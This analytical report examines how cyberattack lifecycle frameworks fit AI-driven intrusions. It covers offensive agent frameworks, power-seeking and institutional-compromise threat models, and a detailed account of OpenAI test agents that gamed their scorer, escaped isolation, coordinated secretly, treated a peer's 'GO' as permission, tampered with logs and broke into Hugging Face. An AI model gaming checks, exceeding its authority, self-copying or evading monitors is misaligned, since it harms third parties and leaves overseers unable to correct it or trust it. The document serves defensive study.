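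The position of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, is compatible with Anthropic's, although the two appear to conflict. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert on software that uses AI agents to automate stages of an attack, CISA wrote that these programs "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" that attackers use. Anthropic's data supports this, since all 13,873 observations fitted an existing category. CISA is describing the individual steps, whereas Anthropic is asking who links them together.

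Suppose an intruder who controls one employee's computer looks for other machines, collects a password and logs in to a file server. Analysts using ATT&CK would label these steps discovery, credential access and lateral movement. The labels are the same whether a person typed each command over two days on a chatbot's advice or an agent did everything in four minutes while attacking fifty other companies. A security team that needs an hour to respond could stop the two-day intrusion but not the four-minute one.

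Autonomy is therefore a property that each stage can have to a different degree, not an additional stage. An investigator would have to record it separately from the stage, by noting who chose the target, who chose the next step, who carried it out, and whether anyone had to approve it. On its own, the "AI-enabled" label that MITRE introduced in October 2026 shows only that AI had some part in a technique.

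### Agentic offensive frameworks

GTG-1002 had to build its own software, but by late 2026 other attackers could download something similar. CISA calls these programs agentic offensive frameworks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* explains that they began as tools for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The best known is ARTEX, which appeared on GitHub in July 2026.

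Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports Microsoft's account of how ARTEX, an offensive AI framework, divides the work of an attack. A person sets the scope, and one model turns it into goals that the software can check. Other agents plan and act, and another reports back to the person. Microsoft found several Chinese and North Korean state groups using ARTEX, but it found no new attack techniques in the framework.

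On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued a warning on 24 November, and CISA did so on 30 November. CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. It did not say how many, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*.

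The warnings all describe frameworks that exploit familiar weaknesses, but they differ on which ones. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the British agency found them using leaked passwords and careless settings rather than known software vulnerabilities. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, says that attackers are mostly going after "known, unfixed issues", but much faster and on a larger scale. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that in some cases attackers gained privileged access in under three hours.

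The frameworks weaken both assumptions behind the Kill Chain. Agents now operate the victim's machines for much of the attack, although a person sets the scope. New versions of a tool also take little effort to make. The security company Infrawatch had found more than 130 variants of ARTEX by 24 November, about four months after its release. Microsoft says attackers using ARTEX can also vary details such as the internet address they connect from. Lockheed Martin's analysts stopped the third email in 2009 partly because the senders had used the same address before.

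Reuse continues, however, because many attackers now share the same few programs. Google's researchers write that the frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch.

Reconnaissance may change more than the later stages. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* that skilled attackers used to concentrate on valuable targets because their time was scarce, while everyone else faced only crude automated scans. He argues that agents make it practical to study an ordinary company's forgotten websites and old code as closely as a skilled person would study a bank's. If Roth is right, attackers will have less need to select targets as the senders did in 2009, when they picked five people.

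The frameworks also need a model to run on, which gives attackers a new reason to steal access to one. Mandiant responded to several break-ins in 2026 in which intruders used a victim's cloud account to run AI models. In some cases the fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day. Underground shops resell this access, so one company may unknowingly pay for the model used to attack another. In ATT&CK's terms, stealing the access is resource development for the later attack.

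After GTG-1002, Anthropic said less experienced groups could "potentially" carry out large attacks of the same kind, as MSSP Alert reported. The Cloud Security Alliance now says ARTEX has let criminals with few resources run complex attacks. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, argues that states keep an advantage in long operations against chosen targets.

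### What Google has observed and what it expects

Google's threat researchers present attackers' progress with AI as a "maturity timeline", and their 2026 reports describe attackers steadily handing more work to AI. In May they had seen an attacker use AI to help find a vulnerability and write code to exploit it, according to Information Age. In September they reported that attackers had built AI into several stages of the lifecycle. One group used agents to take over a cloud resource and then plan, build and run a campaign to steal passwords, all in under six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

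Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 16 November 2026, describes a framework called exploit_agent, which Google found on a server that its operator had left exposed. The framework studies newly released security patches to find the flaws they fix, then writes an exploit and launches it. Google says this is the first time it has seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop".

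The server also held data stolen from victims, so the operator had clearly attacked someone. But because it held scripts for more ordinary attack methods too, the stolen data alone does not show how many break-ins the agents achieved unaided. A note in one file described the project as a "pilot".

Google's claim to a first also bears on GTG-1002, which attacked its targets more than a year earlier. Google counts only what its own researchers have seen, so the two companies' accounts do not strictly contradict each other, but they are easiest to reconcile if people in the Chinese group approved steps that exploit_agent takes alone. The table compares how each system divided the work.

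| | GTG-1002 | ARTEX | exploit_agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people did | Built the software around Claude and gave input at a few key moments | Set the scope of the attack | Set up the server and connected the models |
| What agents decided | What to do next and which data to collect | How to reach the goals within that scope | Which flaw to exploit, with no approval before launch |
| What agents carried out | Stages from reconnaissance to exfiltration | Various stages, including reconnaissance, attacks on passwords and exploitation of web applications | Finding a flaw, writing the exploit and using it |

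Exploit_agent needed the least human involvement during an attack, but the part that Google describes as fully automated covers only gaining access to the target. Most phases of the Unified Kill Chain come after that. GTG-1002 went much further through the chain, with some human help. Ranking the two by a single level of autonomy would hide this difference.

The automation does not always work. After developers patched two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of exploits that did not work appeared online, and security researchers had to check each one. Google counted 22 exploits for previously unknown flaws in August 2026, up from an average of 8 a month in 2025, but that count does not show how many were developed with AI.

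In November 2025, Google predicted that attackers would increasingly use agents to automate steps across the attack lifecycle, which matches what it later reported. It now expects human involvement to fall further and the attacks to become stealthier and more sophisticated as the frameworks and models improve. Greater stealth would remove an advantage defenders now have. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre recommends decoy systems partly because agents that put speed before stealth are likely to run into them.

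## Intrusions by AI systems that no human ordered

The groups behind GTG-1002 and the ARTEX attacks chose their targets. When an AI system acts on its own, no person has chosen the target, and the agent may break in only because doing so would help it finish an assigned task. This is a problem for analysts, who predict an adversary's next steps from its aims. The agent's aim may be as ordinary as passing a test, and the intrusion may surprise the agent's operator as much as the victim.

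It helps to ask separately whether the agent exceeded its authority, whether it knowingly acted against its operator's wishes, and whether the operator could still stop it. "Knowingly" here means only that the agent's recorded reasoning identifies an action as outside its task. It doesn't imply consciousness. Suppose the travel assistant finds a colleague's password in an old email and uses it to get a cheaper hotel rate. It has exceeded its authority, but nobody may have told it that such passwords were off limits, and the company can switch it off in seconds.

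### The Diamond Model

The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis, which Caltagirone and colleagues published in 2013, describes an intrusion by four features instead of a series of stages. These are the adversary, their capability (tools and skills), their infrastructure (servers, accounts and addresses) and the victim. In the 2009 email attack, the capability was the PDF with its exploit and installer, the infrastructure included the Yahoo account and the intruders' server, and the victims were the five recipients. The adversary was unknown. Analysts can leave one feature blank and work from the others, as Lockheed Martin's team did with the third email.

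Bollinger and colleagues chose this model for AI systems partly because it can be used when some of its elements are unknown. Investigators can observe the servers a rogue agent uses and its effects on victims, even though they can't question the agent or its associates. The researchers warn that calling an AI system a "threat actor" risks attributing human intentions to it, and they use the term only for convenience.

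Analysts still find the adversary corner hard to fill in. When they discover a new hacking group with Russian backing, decades of writing on Russian policy help them guess what it wants. A rogue agent comes with no such background, so one practitioner whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed called it "a decontextualised threat". Several interviewees discussed an agent that was told to get its code accepted and, when a reviewer rejected it, tried to damage the reviewer's reputation. This served its task in a way, but an analyst looking for theft or sabotage would not have expected it.

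### Power-seeking agents and institutional compromise

Bollinger and colleagues use the Diamond Model to describe two threat models, which they present as points on a spectrum.

| | Power-seeking agent | Institutional compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | An agent that has escaped its developer's control, and any copies of it | An agent that an institution deployed legitimately |
| Capability | Technical skills, which increase as it gains computing power | Authorised access, and plausible explanations for its decisions |
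| Infrastructure | Outside computing services, accounts and money | The institution's own systems |
| Victim | The developer first, then cloud companies and the public | The institution itself, and people who depend on it |

In the scenario for the first model, an agent inside an AI laboratory faces an evaluation that could lead to its modification or shutdown. Over several weeks, it obtains extra computing power through requests that look legitimate and copies itself to outside servers. By the time researchers try to isolate it, several copies are running elsewhere. The agent acquires resources because they help with whatever goal it already has, and the harm is an unintended side effect.

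In the second scenario, a defence ministry gives a logistics system access to its inventories, transport and budgets. The system optimizes for efficiency so aggressively that its purchases depart from what commanders intended, but officials who ask accept its explanations. Six months later a conflict begins and frontline units run short of supplies. By then the ministry's procedures depend on the system, so nobody can override it quickly.

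The diamond fits the second model poorly because there is no intrusion, there may be no single event to investigate, and the organisation operating the system is also its victim. Investigators already know which system acted, so they have to decide whether its behaviour amounts to compromise or only to zealous optimisation. Bollinger and colleagues give a small real example from December 2025. An Amazon Web Services coding agent, asked to fix a routine bug, deleted and rebuilt the live environment, causing a 13-hour outage.

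They considered the second model possible with existing technology, while the first needed abilities that AI systems had not fully demonstrated. They also described a path between the two, in which an authorised system begins to acquire outside resources without permission. Their paper, dated 23 June 2026, states that nobody had yet confirmed a real loss-of-control incident that could be used to test the models.

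### Grading the warning signs

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines loss of control by the operator's position. The AI system has departed from its authorised limits so far that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. The institute lists seven indicators that this may be coming:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
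- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation
- gradual drift in behaviour

It then grades the evidence for them. The text refers to five warning levels, although the list runs from 0 to 5.

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled evaluations |
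| 2 | Isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several research findings on one indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents with a consistent pattern across deployments |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, with harm at scale and few ways to contain it |

The levels mostly reflect how often and where a behaviour appears, so they are more useful to a regulator following a trend than to an investigator with a single case. They also rest on the assumption that a controlled evaluation is a mild setting.

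### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a target program with a specified flaw that it must exploit to retrieve data called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep off the internet and mostly isolated from one another. They got around both restrictions, and some broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model was responsible for most of this activity.

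The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions from their logs.

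The agents were trying to score well on ExploitGym, and their motive had little to do with Hugging Face. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the test's target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to generate the flags without exploiting anything. But they had also read the paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. Many of them then set out to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

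The two reports differ on what the agents hoped to find at Hugging Face. OpenAI calls looking up solutions a primary driver of the incident, while METR puts more weight on the agents' interest in the scorer. METR classified 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and found that about 60% mainly wanted information about the scorer and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR adds that these motives were often hard to tell apart and that it didn't have time to check the classification carefully. The agents could have passed without the search by submitting the flags they already had, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag.

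It is harder to say how far the agents got, because OpenAI's post gives two descriptions and doesn't reconcile them. The summary describes commands run on dozens of Hugging Face servers, full control of one server, and access to limited private data and to credentials for the company's messaging platform. The timeline describes administrator-equivalent or host-level access across several clusters of servers, and stolen credentials from four regions, which sounds considerably worse. Some agents also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Others turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says its customer data and products were unaffected.

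### Authority, knowledge and control

The agents exceeded their authority. Their instructions limited each agent to one flaw in one target program, and Hugging Face was not part of the exercise.

Accounts differ on whether the agents knew the attack was unauthorised. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR had the agents' recorded reasoning and found frequent statements that the attack was out of bounds. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." These accounts are compatible, since an agent can identify an action as unauthorised without having any interest in causing damage. METR's evidence is better on whether the agents identified the attack as unauthorised, because intrusion logs record what an agent did but not how it reasoned.

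METR's evidence has weaknesses too. METR tested for this awareness on samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it.

Agents rarely stopped when they recognised a limit. METR counted 533 agents that were already on the message board and active during the attack, and more than 90% of them joined in. A few declined, including one that called the activity malicious. Agents did observe some limits, but inconsistently. When one agent proposed politely emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another objected that this would be social engineering, although the group was already attacking the company that hosted the data.

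In a more worrying exchange described by OpenAI, an agent that was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm, and paused. Another agent, which had no authority to approve the action, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. The payments agent that trusted a hijacked assistant made a similar mistake, but an attacker was behind that request.

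OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew about them, but finding out took a long time. One of its teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

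OpenAI could still end the test, so this was not a full loss of control by the institute's definition. But for more than a week OpenAI didn't know that it needed to end the test, so its ability to do so was of little use during that time.

The intrusion does not fit clearly into one warning level. It began in a controlled evaluation, which suggests Level 1, but it caused measurable harm at another company, which is one of the criteria for Level 4. It also showed several indicators. The agents acquired resources without permission and coordinated in ways that circumvented human control, which the institute includes under manipulation. They harmed a real company in pursuit of a passing score, which looks like goal misgeneralisation. Whether there was strategic concealment depends on whether deceiving an automated scorer counts or only deceiving people. At least 20% of the agents METR studied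 expressed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% did so in small tests. In the cases METR saw, they reasoned about fooling the scorer, never about fooling people.

The case falls between Bollinger and colleagues' two threat models. Like the logistics system in one model, the agents started with a legitimate task on their operator's computers. They then acquired outside access without permission, like the power-seeking agent in the other, and some gathered credentials that helped the group but not their own tasks. But they showed little of that agent's self-preservation. Several volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, including one whose peers asked it to accept "permadeath". OpenAI had also told the agents to hack something, so attacking a real company was a smaller departure from their instructions than it would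 be for a logistics system.

### Familiar and unfamiliar stages

The table compares the main events with the stages and tactics of the older models.

| Event | Nearest stage or tactic | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gives the agents a legitimate task | None | No adversary has chosen a victim |
| Agents look for material about the test on Hugging Face | Reconnaissance | Well |
| An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed online | Credential access | Well |
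| Agents run commands on the company's servers | Exploitation, execution | Well |
| Agents gain higher permissions and reach more servers | Privilege escalation, lateral movement | Well |
| Agents assign work to one another | Command and control | Partly, because no person directs them |
| Agents test ways to falsify their records | Defense evasion | Partly, because they want to fool the scorer and not Hugging Face |
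| Agents take on the group's aims and accept its permission | None | The older models assume that the attacker's aims are settled |
| Agents copy private data | Collection, exfiltration | Well |
| Agents try to get a passing score | Actions on objectives | Poorly, because the objective is at OpenAI and not at the victim |

Hugging Face did not need the unfamiliar rows to respond, because the attack it saw was unusually busy but made of recognisable parts. It cut off the intruders on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, several days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the source.

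The familiar stages of a cyberattack began when agents left the test environment, but OpenAI's best chances to intervene came earlier, when agents with impossible tasks kept trying and began to work together. OpenAI therefore needed a lifecycle model that included those earlier stages. An analyst at Hugging Face would have struggled to infer the intruders' aims from the data they took, because the explanation was in a paper about a hacking test.

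### Incidents at other organisations

Anthropic has also disclosed breaches by its own models. Before deciding that an agent exceeded its authority, investigators need to check its instructions and set-up. If a test is misconfigured so that a real company appears to be part of it, an agent can attack that company while following its instructions as written, and most of the fault lies with whoever configured the test.

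The UK AI Security Institute has published an incident report on unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing. METR notes that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards, as OpenAI's research model did. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI said the incidents involving the institute and Irregular, an AI security company, were unrelated to its own.

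OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability with some of their usual safeguards switched off, and the institute's report also concerns cyber tests. These cases are poor evidence of how often an AI assistant doing ordinary office work would break into a computer system.

### Alignment failure or security failure

Many people read the July intrusion as a failure of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. OpenAI identifies four patterns behind the intrusion: cheating to obtain rewards, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. When it reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had increased over the run and that training had reinforced them. Unauthorised communication had also increased, and OpenAI believes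 it began when models generalised from exercises in which they were supposed to work together. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, calls the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and suggests it might be the last.

Others see a failure of ordinary security. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI had software that monitors models' reasoning for misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. It now estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. On this reading, a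 company ran untrusted programs that were good at hacking, watched them too little and responded late, which explains what went wrong without a theory of machine goals.

OpenAI's best experimental evidence suggests that both the model and the conditions in which it ran mattered. After the incident, the company measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. With the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100. The model's weights presumably stayed the same, so the reduction came from the change in conditions. But the tendency was still in the model and could return whenever someone removed those instructions and software, as researchers deliberately do when measuring what a model can do. The exact factor deserves some caution because OpenAI was testing its own model and already knew what to look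 for.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for a middle view in their project. OpenAI also reached a mixed conclusion, calling the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Before the intrusion, Bollinger and colleagues had made the related point that loss of control is a property of the system in which a model operates, not of the model alone.

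How these intrusions are interpreted affects what a framework must contain. If they are a security problem, the existing tactics are nearly sufficient, and the main change is that a company must treat its own agents as possible intruders. Google DeepMind and several independent authors have adapted ATT&CK in this way, treating AI systems as insider threats.

If the problem is alignment, a list of attack stages starts too late, because the behaviour developed during training in May and June and reached Hugging Face in July. It looks a little like a backdoor on the grid of attack stages and development stages. But nobody planted it, so a threat model that begins by listing possible attackers would leave it out, and testers have no secret trigger to find.

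A framework for the middle view would have to cover training and operation together. For each step, it would record the tactic, whether anyone had authorised the step, whether the agent had identified it as out of bounds in its reasoning, and who could have stopped it. It would also have to split the adversary corner of the Diamond Model into two entries, the system that acted and the organisation responsible for it. For the July intrusion, these would be the agents and OpenAI, with Hugging Face as a victim. In the defence ministry case, the responsible organisation and the victim would be the same.

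## Whether these attacks follow a fixed sequence

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents went through most of the familiar stages of an intrusion, although nobody had planned those stages as a sequence. A kill chain assumes more than a set of recognisable stages. Its promise that a defender can stop an attack by breaking one link depends on three premises:

1. An attack consists of distinct stages.
2. Later stages depend on earlier ones.
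3. Defenders can observe the stages while there is still time to act.

Ee and colleagues quote a 2015 Lockheed Martin guide that gives the strongest version of the second premise, that attackers "must completely progress through all phases for success."

That premise combines two claims, that every stage is necessary and that the stages come in order. Suppose a login requires a password and a code from an employee's phone. An attacker can steal them in either order but needs both, so protecting either one keeps the attacker out. Stopping any one stage is therefore sure to stop the attack only if every stage is necessary, but the order doesn't have to be fixed. Knowing the order helps a defender who finds an intruder at one stage work out what the intruder has already done and will try next.

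### Whether the stages are distinct

*The AI Kill Chain*, Pillar Security's account of its own test attacks, merges several of the usual stages, which reduces the sequence to four steps. It merges them because, when a confused model makes a series of tool calls, each call can be a separate attack technique, and lateral movement and command and control both happen within the series.

The attacker's text can also do several jobs at once. The EchoLeak email, for example, was both the weapon and the means of delivery. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the components of an injection separately from the stages of the attack. Because one component can serve several stages and one stage can involve several components, the paper favors a table of these connections over "a forced sequential diagram."

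Merged stages can still be defended against separately. If an assistant reads a hostile email, searches for invoices and sends them out, a company could block any of those three steps. The first premise therefore still holds as a claim about what an attacker has to do. But the steps may be only seconds apart, which may leave no time for a person to intervene between them. Splunk's *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics* makes a similar point about AI as the attacker's tool, noting that agents can run a whole kill chain in minutes.

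### Skipped stages and the case for ATT&CK

Ee and colleagues prefer ATT&CK to the Cyber Kill Chain for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They regard the Kill Chain as an idealised description that attackers don't always follow, while ATT&CK accounts for attackers skipping stages or jumping back and forth. They also find the Kill Chain's stages too broad to connect easily with specific defences, a problem that was partly why MITRE created ATT&CK.

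ATT&CK has practical limits too. In a 2020 survey of large and medium-sized companies that Ee and colleagues cite, 81% used it, but only 57% of respondents found it helpful for identifying gaps in their security tools.

Ee and colleagues also noted in 2023 that attacks on machine-learning systems could need relatively little build-up. A spy might work for a long time to establish a presence in a company's network, whereas anyone could type a prompt injection into a public chatbot. They were unsure whether this difference would last, and their observation fits recent attacks less well. Brodt and colleagues found that attacks in 2023 crossed only two or three stages of their promptware kill chain, but attacks in 2025 and early 2026 routinely crossed four or more.

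Even the longest attacks in Brodt and colleagues' table of 36 cases include only five of the seven stages. Only initial access and actions on objective appear in every case. Persistence appears in 17, so a perfect defence against persistence would not have stopped the other 19. Many of the cases are researchers' demonstrations, so these proportions are a poor guide to what criminals do. But a single working attack without persistence is enough to show that attacks don't always need it.

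### Agents that already have access

In an article contributed to The Hacker News (2026), the security company Reco argues that the kill chain is obsolete once an attacker compromises a company's agent. In the traditional model, intruders "have to earn every inch of access." A compromised agent may already have broad permissions, a history that shows where the data is, and a legitimate reason to move that data between systems. Reco says the attacker therefore skips every stage that security teams have learned to detect.

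Reco's claim is too strong, because the attacker still has to compromise the agent. Reco's own example is the open-source agent OpenClaw, where it says about 12% of the add-ons in the public marketplace were malicious. But someone had to publish those add-ons and users had to install them. These steps are delivery and installation in the Cyber Kill Chain. Reco also sells software that monitors agents, so it has a commercial interest in presenting older methods as inadequate. Its argument does hold for the middle of an attack, where the agent's existing access can replace discovery, privilege escalation and lateral movement.

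Splunk defends the older models by pointing out that an attacker's AI agent outside a network must still find a way in. This doesn't contradict Reco's narrower point, which is about the victim's own agent inside the network.

Bollinger and colleagues compare ATT&CK, the Diamond Model and the Cyber Kill Chain as ways of detecting loss of control over AI agents that act without any attacker. They judge the Kill Chain "the least transferable" because autonomous AI behaviour may not follow its sequence. Of eight behaviours that might reveal a loss of control, they match five to ATT&CK, five to the Diamond Model and only one to the Kill Chain. That one is a system's gradual departure from its authorised way of making decisions, and they mark the Kill Chain's applicability to it as limited.

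The July intrusion, which came after this judgement, partly supports it. The agents had begun to cooperate before any stage of the Kill Chain, and during the attack different agents could be at different stages at the same time. But some stages still depended on earlier ones, since the agents needed a way into Hugging Face's servers before they could run commands there.

### Whether defenders can observe the stages

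*SoK*, a review of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), describes attacks in which one tool prepares the conditions for another. An agent might use a code tool to write a file that later misleads the tool that reads it. Each step can look harmless on its own, and the delay between an injection and the action it causes makes the two hard to connect.

Bollinger and colleagues adapt a formula from AI evaluation to handle actions that are suspicious only in context. They write the probability of a behaviour as p(v | π, θ). A defender can observe the behaviour v and its context π, but not θ, the system's hidden properties, such as what it is really optimising for. For example, backing up data during business hours is normal, but the same backup to an outside server at three in the morning should trigger an alert. A list of malicious files would not distinguish the two, because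 both use a legitimate backup program.

Splunk's *Why Assume AI Breach is the Next Evolution in Security* argues more optimistically that every stage still offers a chance to detect the attack. It adds that defenders must be able to act at machine speed. Both claims hold only if defenders have the right records, including the user's original request.

### Strict order, partial order and no order

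In a strict order, every pair of stages has a fixed sequence. In a partial order, some stages must precede others, but the rest can come in any order. In an unordered list, no stage has to precede another.

Brodt and colleagues call their model a kill chain, but its stages are only partly ordered and some are optional. Initial access comes first, jailbreaking second and actions on objective last. Persistence must precede command and control, because the attacker can't keep sending instructions to an agent without a lasting hold on it. Reconnaissance and lateral movement can occur at any point between jailbreaking and actions on objective. If an attack used each of the seven stages once, these rules would permit 12 of the 5,040 possible sequences.

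The rule about persistence holds in both cases for which Brodt and colleagues record command and control, although persistence lasted only for the session in the Reprompt attack on Microsoft Copilot. A third case shows how much the rule depends on definitions. A web page got Claude's computer-use agent to install ordinary malware, which then contacted the attacker even though nothing persisted in the agent. Brodt and colleagues count this as running the attacker's code, which can start a separate, conventional kill chain. Protecting only the agent's memory would not have prevented this attack.

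| Claim about the stages | What follows if a defender stops one | Model that needs the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Strict order, with every stage necessary | The attempt fails, and the defender knows which stages came before | Cyber Kill Chain |
| Partial order, with some stages optional | Only the stages that depend on it fail | Promptware kill chain |
| No order | The attacker loses one technique or tactic and may not need it | ATT&CK |

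The Unified Kill Chain needs only a typical order, which can suggest where to look next but can't rule anything out.

NVIDIA answers part of the objection by adding a loop to its AI Kill Chain. After hijacking an agent, the attacker can use it to poison more data or rewrite its goals, and then hijack it again. Hijacking now comes both before and after poisoning, but the steps still have a partial order if each round is counted separately, because the first hijack leads to the second poisoning, which leads to the second hijack.

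However, the loop makes the attack harder to stop. Once a hijacked agent has copied hostile text into other documents, deleting the original forum post is not enough. NVIDIA leaves the loop out of its worked example because the application follows a fixed process. Breaking one link is most likely to stop an attack on that kind of application.

Others defend the chain as an aid to thinking. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may skip stages, merge them, or carry out several at once, and offer their model as "a tool for structured thinking." Bollinger and colleagues say that frameworks are valuable because they make analysts think systematically, even if they don't predict exactly what will happen.

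A chain is still useful as a checklist when attacks don't follow its order, but it can no longer show defenders where to break an attack, which was its original purpose. A security team that goes through the stages may discover that nobody checks what its agent saves to memory. The team can't tell from the checklist whether fixing this would stop a particular attack, because the attack may not use memory. To find out, the team has to trace the routes an attack could take through its own system.

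### Causal threat graphs

A causal threat graph maps the routes an attack can take. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's version, each node is a part or state of the system, and each arrow shows how one node can affect another. The analyst labels each arrow with the attacker's technique and the conditions it needs, and marks where a defence could block it. Unlike a chain, which is a single path, a graph can show several paths to the same harm.

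Suppose a company keeps its customers' live orders in a production database and has a copy for testing. An engineer tells a coding agent to "reset the orders database before tonight's tests", meaning the copy. The agent has a password that works on both databases, and it deletes the live one. The Amazon Web Services outage of December 2025 was similar, and Bollinger and colleagues say it set off no standard security alarm.

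The Cyber Kill Chain has little to offer here, because there was no attacker and only the damage at the end resembles a stage.

The graph for this case has three arrows, running from the engineer's message to the model, from the model to the database tool, and from the tool to the deletion of the live orders. The engineer is honest, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat every user's input as untrusted, so the message is a valid starting point. They measure the shortest such route as the privilege-escalation distance:

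PED = min dist(u, π), over all u in U and π in Π

U is the set of untrusted inputs, and Π is the set of privileged actions, such as deleting live data. (Π is unrelated to the π in Bollinger and colleagues' formula.) The distance is the number of arrows from U to Π, which is three in this case.

If the agent also reads customers' support tickets, an attacker could write a ticket telling it to delete the orders. This route runs through the system that retrieves tickets and joins the engineer's route at the model. A ticket filter would block only the attack, and clearer instructions from engineers would prevent only the mistake. Removing the password's permission to delete live data blocks both routes, because both depend on it. An analyst who drew only the attacker's chain could miss that the routes share this weakness and that it existed before anyone sent a ticket.

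But the distance is a crude measure. Dehghantanha and Homayoun normally count every arrow equally and treat a higher number as more barriers to an attack. If the company added a second agent that forwarded every request to the first without checking it, the distance would rise to four even though the orders would be no safer. The graph also has no loops, whereas agents repeatedly act, save the results and plan again. An analyst would have to draw a later session separately to show a false memory returning in it.

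### STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes from safety engineering and does not assume an attacker. Analysts model a system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback, and look for ways that control could fail. The method is based on STAMP, a theory in which accidents happen when a system moves outside limits that its controllers should have enforced. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply STPA to AI in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*.

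STPA has four steps. In the first, the analyst identifies the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. In the database case, the loss is the customers' orders, and the hazard is a state in which the live database has been deleted and the company has no usable backup.

The analyst then draws the control structure. The engineer controls the agent, and the agent controls the databases through a tool. The agent is therefore both a controller and something the engineer is supposed to control. Feedback runs from the databases to the agent and from the agent to the engineer.

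The third step is to find unsafe control actions, which are commands that create a hazard in a particular context. In STPA, a missing command is also unsafe if the system needed it.

| How a control action can be unsafe | Example in the database case |
|---|---|
| A controller gives a harmful command | The agent deletes the live database |
| A controller fails to give a necessary command | The engineer does not cancel the deletion when the agent announces it |
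| A command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent deletes the database before the backup finishes |
| A command stops too soon or continues too long | The agent stops restoring the backup before all the orders have returned |

Finally, the analyst looks for causes throughout the control structure. One possible cause is that a controller's process model, its picture of the thing it controls, is wrong. The agent mistook the live database for the copy. The engineer may also have wrongly believed that the agent could reach only the copy. If the tool reported "reset complete" without naming the database, that message would not have alerted either of them to the mistake.

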